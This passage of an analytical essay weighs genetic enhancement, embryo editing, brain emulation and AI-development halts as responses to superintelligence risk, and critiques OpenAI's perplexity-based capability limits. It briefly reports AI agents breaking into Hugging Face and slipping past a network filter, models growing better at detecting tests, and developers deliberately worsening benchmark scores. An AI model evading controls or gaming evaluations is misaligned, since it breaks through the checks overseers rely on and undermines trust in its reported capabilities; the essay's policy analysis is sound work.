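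In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new set of models with the slogan "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the company's claim of 14 IQ points, which is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Nucleus calculated that gap correctly, but it was the wrong figure to advertise, because parents who don't use the service would get a roughly average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one. The company's own white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points, which matches the formula.

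A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection holds even if the 19% figure is right. That figure implies a correlation of about 0.44 between score and ability among siblings, so the higher-scoring of two embryos would be the more intelligent in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

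In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for American fertility doctors, concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. One reason for caution, according to *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, is that most of the data come from models rather than children. The first baby selected with a polygenic score was born in mid-2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. That child is now six, so researchers will have to wait until about 2040 to compare adults who were selected as embryos with adults who weren't.

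### From a score to a child

Even an accurate average is a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues work through a case in which the score explains 15% of the variance in IQ and parents of average IQ choose from ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range is 88 to 125, and the chance of a below-average IQ is still about one in four. They also tested a height score on 28 large families with adult children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average.

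Losses during IVF remove much of the gain. The top embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant, or may miscarry, and the parents then have to use the next one. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. In the model, a score that would in theory gain 3 points from ten embryos gained 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Young couples without fertility problems would lose less, but they would have to undergo hormone treatment and surgery they don't otherwise need.

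For a society that wants more people who can solve very hard problems, the number of exceptionally intelligent people matters more than average intelligence. A gain of 5 IQ points would make a child nearly three times as likely to have an IQ above 145. But only about one American birth in 40 results from IVF. If all those parents selected embryos for intelligence and every child gained the full 5 points, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 5%. That increase would be welcome, but much smaller than what AI companies achieve by releasing a new model.

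### Editing embryos

Embryo selection limits parents to the embryos they have. Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA, so it could in principle add variants that neither parent carries. *Embryo editing for intelligence*, a set of notes its writer has since abandoned as obsolete, adds that editing could improve even a single embryo, whereas selection needs several to compare.

Editing embryos requires much better knowledge of genetics than choosing between them. A variant can predict intelligence simply because people usually inherit it together with the variant that has the effect. Such a variant helps in choosing an embryo, but editing it does not change intelligence. Suppose a correct edit adds 0.3 IQ points and scientists pick the right variant half the time. A gain of 10 points would then take about 67 edits. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of causing serious damage, only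 about half of the embryos would escape it.

Heritable editing is routine in animals. Chinese researchers produced gene-edited monkeys in 2014, and in April 2025 the FDA approved pigs edited to resist a viral disease. But breeders can discard animals when the editing fails. When a group at Columbia University tried to correct a gene for blindness in human embryos in 2020, about half the embryos lost all or large pieces of a chromosome. Newer methods that don't cut both strands of the DNA should be safer, but no one has shown they are safe enough for a pregnancy. Researchers have announced the birth of only three edited children, none edited for intelligence.

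### Generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the selection many times before anyone was born. Carl Shulman described it in 2009, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, and developed it in the 2014 paper with Bostrom. A laboratory would choose the highest-scoring embryos from several couples and turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm. It would then cross these to make new embryos and start again. Shulman and Bostrom thought the eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less.

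Ten rounds of selection would add 50 IQ points in about five years if each round added 5, but later rounds would add less. The selected embryos would become more alike, leaving less to choose from, and a score based on ordinary people would become less reliable for combinations of genes that nobody has had. IQ scores that high also lose their meaning, because tests rank people against other people. The children would be less closely related to the couple raising them, and careless selection could concentrate harmful recessive genes.

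The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs this way in 2016 and got healthy pups from them. In 2025, researchers in Oregon used the nuclei of human skin cells to make 82 eggs, but fewer than one in ten developed into embryos at the usual stage for transfer, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Forecasters' median estimate for the first human birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm is 2033, according to the EA Forum. Apparently nobody has completed several rounds of the whole cycle in any mammal.

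With all these methods, the child then has to grow up. A child conceived in January 2027 will turn 20 in the autumn of 2047, and most researchers need several more years of training before they do important work. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 even after ten years of delay, when that child would be 12 or 13. Editing the brains of living adults would avoid the wait, but the editing molecules would have to reach billions of neurons, and many of the relevant variants probably act while the brain is developing.

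### The pause of 1974

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics, because the usual laboratory bacterium is related to one that lives in the human gut. Several signatories were leaders in this research, and Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

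About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow a voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments. They allowed most of the experiments to resume but continued to rule out a few. Precautions increased with the estimated risk and included using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned these decisions into guidelines and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. It began relaxing the rules within a few years, as the work continued without accidents. The graded precautions later influenced AI policy, when Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on biologists' biosafety levels.

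Compliance wasn't perfect. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. Private companies weren't formally bound by the guidelines, though most said they followed them. Soviet weapons scientists took up genetic engineering in secret.

The pause was easy to accept because it covered a few kinds of experiment, lasted months and had a meeting planned to end it. The 2023 letter on AI also called for a limited pause, of six months, but it asked companies to stop their main line of work, and most of its signatories didn't run those companies. The July 2026 letter resembles Berg's more closely because its signatories build frontier models, although Berg's group actually stopped. It is hard to say what Asilomar prevented. Recombinant DNA turned out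 to be less dangerous than many participants had feared, so the absence of accidents is weak evidence that the precautions were needed.

### He Jiankui

In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Ten years later, the Statement on Superintelligence set almost the same two conditions for building superintelligence.

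The restraint on gene editing lasted three years, until November 2018, when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 because a mutation in it protects some people against HIV. The edits didn't reproduce that mutation, and one girl seems to have kept a working copy of the gene. The father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm. The editing therefore exposed the girls to risks for very little benefit.

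Chinese guidelines had prohibited pregnancies with gene-edited embryos since 2003 but carried no specific criminal penalty. A court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A third edited child was born in 2019 from a pregnancy that had begun before He's arrest.

Several American scientists had known what He was planning, and some had advised him against it, but none raised the alarm publicly. He also pointed to a 2017 report in which the American National Academies had said that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, which he could tell himself he was meeting. When a halt depends on conditions and nobody has the authority to decide whether they are met, the most impatient person can decide for himself. The Statement on Superintelligence has the same gap unless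 a law or treaty names who decides.

The experiment became public because a journalist found its registration documents and He Jiankui had prepared videos to announce it. A doctor could probably keep such a birth secret, because an edited baby looks like any other and hospitals don't routinely compare a newborn's whole genome with its parents', so there may be more edited children than the three in the official total.

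### The bans and the companies testing them

Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that explicitly permitted it. The American restriction is unusually fragile because it depends on a clause that Congress has added to a spending law every year since 2015. The clause stops the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos. If Congress left it out once, companies could apply to run such trials.

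In May 2025 three international and American bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Many of their members develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, which the moratorium would not affect. These members also have a commercial reason to support it, because another scandal like He Jiankui's could frighten patients and regulators away from their products. A restraint is more likely to hold when a powerful part of the industry benefits from it, and few AI companies would benefit from restraints on AI.

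New companies challenged the consensus that same year. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, and Preventive, in San Francisco, said they wanted to develop embryo editing to prevent serious inherited diseases. Preventive raised about $30 million and reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Its investors include Sam Altman, who has also put money into AI and brain implants, and his husband. Both companies promised to do safety research first, which most bans allow. Neither is trying to raise intelligence, but methods for safely making several edits to prevent disease would also bring enhancement closer.

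Embryo selection has escaped most of these restraints. The United States has no federal law against choosing embryos by their predicted intelligence. Britain permits embryo testing only for listed serious conditions, but in 2025 some British patients used data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company for scoring, which patients can do without their clinic breaking the law.

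Public disapproval may not last either. Surveys cited on the EA Forum found that between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF before 1978, which became much more favourable after the first healthy IVF baby was born. If a company produced a healthy edited child, the bans could quickly lose support.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

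Heritable editing is easy to give up. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing embryos, so editing offers a real advantage to only a few. Its customers would also wait decades to see most of the benefits, whereas frontier AI makes money within months of a model's release. Preventive's $30 million is tiny next to Anthropic's record share offering. A moratorium on editing has faced curiosity and ambition, but hardly any of the commercial pressure that a moratorium on AI would face.

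AI should be easier to restrain than embryo editing in one respect, because regulators would have fewer developers to watch. Training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre, while thousands of fertility clinics exist, many laboratories can edit genes, and an embryologist needs only one room. But gene editors have much less to gain from breaking the rules than AI developers do, which is probably a large part of why there has been only one known violation.

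A ban with one known violation in several decades is a success for gene editing, but the same record might be a complete failure for superintelligence. He Jiankui's experiment may have harmed three children, and governments had years to tighten their laws before anyone repeated it. A genetic edit spreads only through descendants, which takes generations, whereas a dangerous AI system that a company trained secretly might be running on thousands of computers within a day.

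Regulators in both fields also have to decide whether to restrict methods or results. Lawmakers banned editing but mostly left selection alone, although parents could use either to seek a more intelligent child. This made sense while selection achieved very little. If iterated selection starts to work, it could produce far larger changes than editing can today, without anyone altering genes directly. Many bans on editing wouldn't clearly cover this. A limit on the computation used to train AI models leaves a similar gap, because a company that can't train a larger model may still get much better results by running its existing one for longer.

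## Plans that hold AI back while people are enhanced

A genetically enhanced child conceived in 2027 couldn't do research on AI until about 2050, and superintelligence may well arrive sooner. Some people therefore want governments or companies to hold AI back first, so that humans have time to become more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed a strict plan of this kind, and OpenAI published a much looser one in November 2026.

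### Stop first, then enhance

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes their plan for a treaty, like the one their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted, that would make AI companies stop frontier development. Society would then invest far more in raising human intelligence, and the smarter researchers this produced would have years or decades to solve alignment before anyone built superintelligence.

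Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to win a race against AI, so their plan requires AI development to halt while people are enhanced. They are unsure that enhancement will work and recommend it only as the most promising of several options. People who dislike enhancement can still support the halt.

Enhancing people gives a halt in AI development a purpose. *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026), an EA Forum post on genetic enhancement, compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing water out of a leaking boat without patching the hull.

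The plan makes sense only if alignment has to work on the first critical attempt and today's researchers can't reliably tell a good alignment plan from a bad one. It also requires that somewhat more intelligent people could tell the difference and would still have human motives.

### One critical attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure. If a design method works half the time, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the first failure kills everyone, the chance stays at 50%.

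In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the blogger tsvibt makes a broader argument that extra intelligence should help good projects more than bad ones, because good outcomes take more understanding. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, by which tsvibt mostly means large gains, such as 30 or 50 IQ points. Someone trying to build powerful AI can fail repeatedly and learn each time, while someone trying to make it safe may get only one chance. Helping is also harder than harming. For example, anyone can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next.

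One reply is that developers see alignment fail in weaker systems first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died, and OpenAI changed its controls. But another agent got past a network filter two months later. A method that controls a weak system may also fail on one that can resist correction. The premise is plausible for AI that could overpower its developers, but wrong for anything weaker. How much developers can learn from weaker systems depends on how suddenly AI becomes more capable.

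### Telling good plans from bad ones

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they knew how to make gold, even though knowing how should feel different from merely believing that one knows.

An example with invented numbers shows why rejecting bad plans matters so much. Suppose that one alignment plan in 20 would work, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. Only 19% of the approved plans would then work. If more capable reviewers approved just 1% of the bad plans, that share would rise to 83%, even if they were no better at inventing plans or recognising good ones.

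Yudkowsky and Soares's model for such people is Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They think that people one or two steps above Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting unworkable ideas to work.

The history of science gives this mixed support. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and Einstein spent much of his last three decades on an unsuccessful unified theory. Newton lacked modern chemistry, and the plan calls for people more able than either man. But nobody has observed such people, so Yudkowsky and Soares are extrapolating from a trend that known geniuses don't clearly show.

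A commenter on tsvibt's second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, suggests that good strategic judgement may have little to do with intelligence, since several million people probably have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is evidence against the hope that enhanced people would take up alignment without being recruited, but weaker evidence about what they could achieve if an institute hired them to do it.

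### The reversal test

tsvibt also gives a three-line argument. Making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk of extinction. Today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk. tsvibt admits that this isn't really a proof.

The argument comes from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which asks people who think that raising intelligence would have bad consequences whether safely lowering it would have good ones. Most would say no. Those who say no are claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it, and they need to give a reason. *reversal test*, a LessWrong entry that quotes the paper, explains that few of the possible values of anything can be better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the current value happened to be one of them.

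If the objectors can't give a reason, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of the group with more reliable service preferred their own combination of price and reliability, and under 6% wanted the other group's cheaper one. In the group with less reliable service, 58% preferred what they had, and under 6% wanted to switch.

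*The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis written in reply to the test, points out that the test only moves the burden of proof. There are at least three ways to meet that burden here.

One answer is to reject tsvibt's first line. People would probably have developed AI later if they had been a little less intelligent, so someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger might say that lower intelligence would reduce the risk. That position is consistent with opposing enhancement.

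Another concern is that intelligence has to be matched by other traits. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous. Raising people's IQ without making them wiser could have a similar effect.

Finally, society's institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction might disrupt them. This would normally be a weak objection, because the benefits would outlast the disruption. It is stronger if the danger from AI is greatest in the next few decades, because the disruption could come at the same time.

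### Abler people also build AI

Enhancement could also speed up AI development. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 5 years and the solution in 15. The solution still comes too late, and everyone has 5 fewer years before dangerous AI arrives.

Alignment might gain less from human enhancement than AI research would. In tsvibt's account, AI researchers can run many experiments, see quickly what works and combine their ideas, so large numbers of fairly clever people can work in parallel. Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, and much of their progress is learning why an approach fails. They would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people, who would also need patience and humility.

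A halt removes part of this problem. tsvibt distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas with a lot of computing power, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and may need only an ordinary computer. Inspectors could find and stop most Red research. Enhanced people would be especially good at Blue research, which is much harder to detect.

The draft treaty's research ban relies on few people having the necessary skills. If a group's average IQ rose from 100 to 130 with the same spread, the share above 145 would rise from 0.13% to 16%. The plan needs people in that higher range, but inspectors would also have to watch them.

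tsvibt replies that smarter AI researchers would be more likely to see the danger and stop, and that warnings from obviously abler people would make it harder for others to continue. The events of 2026 are not encouraging. The people who signed the July letter on pacing understood the danger, but their companies went on building more capable models, and intelligence doesn't remove the incentive to race.

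### How long the halt would have to last

The plan also needs a very long halt. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. If the halt and the funding both began in 2027, the first enhanced children could start research at age 25, between about 2057 and 2062. They might then need another decade or more. Another commenter expects enhancement to take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone made larger changes.

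Even the shorter estimate looks optimistic, since today's embryo selection gains only a few IQ points.

*FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* predicts that adult enhancement will also take decades. Geneticists can learn from millions of people who are already alive, while an experiment on an adult's brain might take a year and produce one data point. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility they had in childhood.

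The post concedes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be confident AGI will come that soon, because today's AI systems mostly copy what people have already worked out and remain poor at forming new ideas. That argument has weakened. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that a recent model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

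The post also calculates what faster enhancement would be worth if AGI had the same chance of arriving every year. The table shows the post's figures for annual chances of 10% and 5%, and adds figures for two lower chances that a halt might achieve.

| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Chance of reaching year 40 without it | Chance of reaching year 50 without it | Gain from being ready in year 40 |
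|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 5% | 13% | 8% | 5 points |
| 3% | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| 1% | 67% | 61% | 6 points |

If the risk of extinction is 5% a year, having enhanced researchers solve the problem by year 40 instead of year 50 would prevent extinction in about 5 cases out of 100, assuming they are certain to succeed. If they had only a one-in-five chance of success, the number would fall to about 1.

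The halt matters far more, because lowering its yearly chance of failure from 5% to 1% raises the chance that it lasts 40 years from 13% to 67%. But even 1% is ambitious for a treaty that two governments have to keep in force for that long while algorithms improve.

### Human motives can be dangerous too

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people, unlike AI systems, come "pre-aligned". Enhanced researchers would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and would need to be only modestly smarter than today's best. This is a reasonable argument against expecting alien goals, but it is less reassuring about harmful goals that ordinary humans have. Von Neumann, one of their two examples of a great mind, reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

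Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear that the enhanced would seize power. They think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are already visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution. But nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic. With genetic enhancement, an institution would have to wait until the children had grown up and then choose among them by their conduct, and the people it rejected would be just as intelligent as those it chose.

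tsvibt assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be both impractical and unfair. Wide access makes a seizure of power less likely, since the rest of society becomes more capable too. A small early group might form a close community, share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust it. But wide access also produces far more people who could do forbidden AI research. Each way of distributing enhancement therefore reduces one danger and increases the other.

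### Letting AI solve alignment

A faster option is to have AI systems do the alignment research. Like Scher and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI able to do this would already be dangerous. They add that developers have no set of correct answers to train it on and no reliable way to check its proposals.

The last point also applies to enhanced people. If ordinary people can't judge an alignment plan, they would have to trust the enhanced researchers who approved it. The case for preferring enhanced researchers to AI therefore depends mostly on the researchers' motives, which makes the fear of a seizure of power more serious.

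Clark describes a proposal called co-improvement, in which people and AI choose problems, design experiments and evaluate the results together. Its supporters expect it to be easier to steer than AI that improves itself. Co-improvement can also start now instead of in the 2050s. But in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who had a model's help caught fewer of that model's mistakes.

Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment, but probably not fast enough to keep up with AI-driven advances in pretraining. If he is right, AI-assisted safety research needs a slowdown, as human enhancement does. Both could proceed during the same halt, with researchers using existing models to work on alignment and biology. If that work succeeded early, the halt could end before any enhanced children had grown up.

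### OpenAI's movable limit

OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand. NDTV Profit (2026) attributes the essay to Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could change as confidence in safety methods increases and "as human capabilities grow". Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

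These are principles for a future industry standard, and they commit OpenAI to very little. The essay doesn't name any form of augmentation or promise money for it. Diario TI points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to one that didn't, and that it gives governments no specific role. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, but the company would judge for itself whether it was surrendering control.

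The proposal's effect depends on whether ability with AI tools counts as a human capability. Suppose it does, that AI may be at most twice as capable as people, and that people who use an AI system reach three quarters of its level. If people start at 1, the limit starts at 2. An AI system at that limit would raise its users to 1.5, which would raise the limit to 3. The next system would raise them to 2.25 and the limit to 4.5. The limit would keep rising by half with every generation, so it would never hold AI development back for long.

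If only unaided ability counts, the limit would hardly move for decades, because no implant or genetic method has yet made healthy people much more intelligent. Altman may expect faster progress, since he has invested in brain implants and embryo editing, but the essay doesn't mention either technology.

In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman writes that alignment and the ability to monitor AI will set the limits for now. So for the next few years, his proposal for pacing AI does not involve human enhancement.

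### What perplexity measures

To set the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity along with other tests. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model assigned to the *n* correct tokens. Two models given the same two tokens might score as follows.

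| | Probability of first token | Probability of second token | Average negative log | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Better model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |

On average, the weaker model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and the better model as if it were choosing between two. OpenAI publishes the average negative log, which it calls log-perplexity. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models haven't trained on.

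Pachocki links these scores to the abilities that appeared at each level. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 (recent model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

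Pachocki expects models in the last range to have transformative new abilities, but doesn't know what those will be. He also expects them to be harder to audit and better at detecting tests. He wants companies to agree not to pass a set limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

### Problems with the yardstick

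Pachocki admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies, don't correspond directly to any task people care about, and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score.

The comparison problem arises partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "nowhere" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 0.5. Both give the whole word a probability of 0.25, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Bits per byte solves this by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models then get 2 bits over 7 letters, or about 0.29 bits per byte.

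Companies can also agree to use the same tokens and text. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission and got 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Outsiders still can't check OpenAI's figures, because the test text is private.

Leaving out later training is a more serious problem. According to thezvi, OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from teaching models to reason after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

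The limits are hard to space because the lowest possible score is unknown. If it is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining error, but if it is 0.30, the same step removes about a sixth. Pachocki warns that small improvements near the lowest possible score will bring large gains in intelligence, so later limits would have to be closer together, but nobody knows by how much.

A limit also gives companies a reason to make their models score badly. A developer could leave much of the code out of a model's training data, which would worsen the model's score on OpenAI's test but leave it strong in other fields.

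Perplexity also doesn't suit OpenAI's first principle, which calls for limits relative to people, because it doesn't give a useful comparison with them. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even small language models. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it was still much worse at most jobs. Companies can use perplexity to help decide when to stop for safety work, but they can't use it to tell how much smarter than people a model is.

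### Copying the brain

Whole-brain emulation might enhance people more radically. If a computer could run a copy of an able researcher's mind, it could run many copies, perhaps much faster than a living brain. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered whether developing emulation before AI would make people safer. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's notes on the book, summarises his arguments.

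The case for emulation is that people understand human minds better than artificial ones, that emulations would have human values, and that the transition to superintelligence might be slower. Bostrom doubts all three. Nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave. An emulation could be accurate enough to do useful work but not accurate enough to preserve the person's values, and human values aren't always good. A slower transition would give people more time to respond, but might also leave many competing powers.

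Like research on implants, discoveries about the brain could help AI developers first. Bostrom worries that developers would build neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain, before anyone could copy a whole person.

Even successful emulation may only postpone the danger, because someone might still build superintelligent AI afterwards. That second transition could be safer, since fast and numerous emulations would be closer to the AI's level than people are now, but the longer route carries the risks of both transitions. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, emulation a 15% risk, and AI after emulation a 25% risk. The combined risk of the longer route is 1 − 0.85 × 0.75, or about 36%, slightly lower than 40%. If there is also a 30% chance that the attempt at emulation leads to neuromorphic AI instead, which carries a 50% risk, the total rises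 to just over 40%, slightly more than the risk of going straight to AI.

Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if it was likely to arrive at about the same time as AI. By late 2026 emulation was far behind, and apparently nobody had emulated the whole brain of any mammal. Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and still can't fully reproduce its behaviour in a computer. In 2024 they published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simplified simulation based on it correctly predicted some of the fly's responses to taste. A map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain followed in 2025. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample and has about 86 billion neurons. A map of the connections also doesn't fully show how strong they are or how they change as a person learns.

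Emulation would therefore need a halt at least as long as genetic enhancement does. According to *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, emulation will probably take longer and would be very dangerous. It would also be difficult to combine with a treaty based on chip counts. In a 2008 study, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that even a fairly simple emulation of a human brain would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the output of 1,000 H100 chips. The draft treaty requires countries to register any cluster of more than 16 such chips. Governments would have to write an exception for emulations, and inspectors would have to distinguish a modified human mind from a forbidden AI system.

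## What a delay costs and when it is worth it

Genetic enhancement and brain emulation would both require halting AI development for decades, and people would keep dying of disease and old age during that time. If a safe superintelligence could have saved them, their deaths count against the delay. Several philosophers and economists have tried to work out how much extra safety would justify those deaths.

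### A break-even sum

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a population of 8.2 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if safe and kill everyone if not. A year's delay then saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of universal death by more than about 0.76 percentage points. A twenty-year delay, roughly the time one enhanced generation needs to grow up, would have to lower it by about 15 points.

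These figures are slightly too strict if some risk remains after the delay, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the current risk is *p* and a fraction *d* of people die during the delay, the delay breaks even when it reduces the risk by (1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*). The table shows this reduction in percentage points for three starting risks.

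| Delay | Deaths | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 7 million | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 years | 620 million | impossible | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion | impossible | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| 30 years | 1.9 billion | impossible | impossible | 14.7 |

"Impossible" means that more people would die during the delay than the delay could save, even if it removed the whole risk. So someone who puts the risk at 5% can't justify the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's scenario by counting the lives of people now alive.

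Short delays are much easier to justify. If Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous AI by only two or three days, as Lifland estimated, it needs to lower the risk by about 1 in 20,000 to be worthwhile.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, that everyone's death counts equally, that nothing else would have saved these people, that the world faces no other great danger, and that a failure kills everybody. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time changes how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk of failure to be worthwhile.

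| Assumption | Points needed for one year |
|---|---|
| Original sum | 0.76 |
| Superintelligence prevents half of the deaths | 0.38 |
| It gives the people it saves 10 more years each, while universal death costs the average person 40 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary medicine would have prevented a fifth of the deaths | 0.60 |
| Other dangers have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year | 0.86 |
| A failure kills half of humanity | 1.5 |

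The third row matters because most people who die this year are old. If superintelligence only postponed their deaths a little, the loss from waiting would be small. If it cured ageing, an 80-year-old who died before the cure arrived would lose as much as a child who did.

A slow rollout of cures makes less difference than one might expect, because even if they took five years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still push the whole rollout back by a year. The death rate is also rising as populations age, so a twenty-year delay probably needs closer to 17 points than 15.

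People also differ widely from the average. An American man of 25 has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, and a man of 80 about 6%. If both cared only about their own survival, the older man would accept a year's delay only if it removed about thirty times as much risk as the younger man would require. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should hurry more.

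### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, while its critics often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

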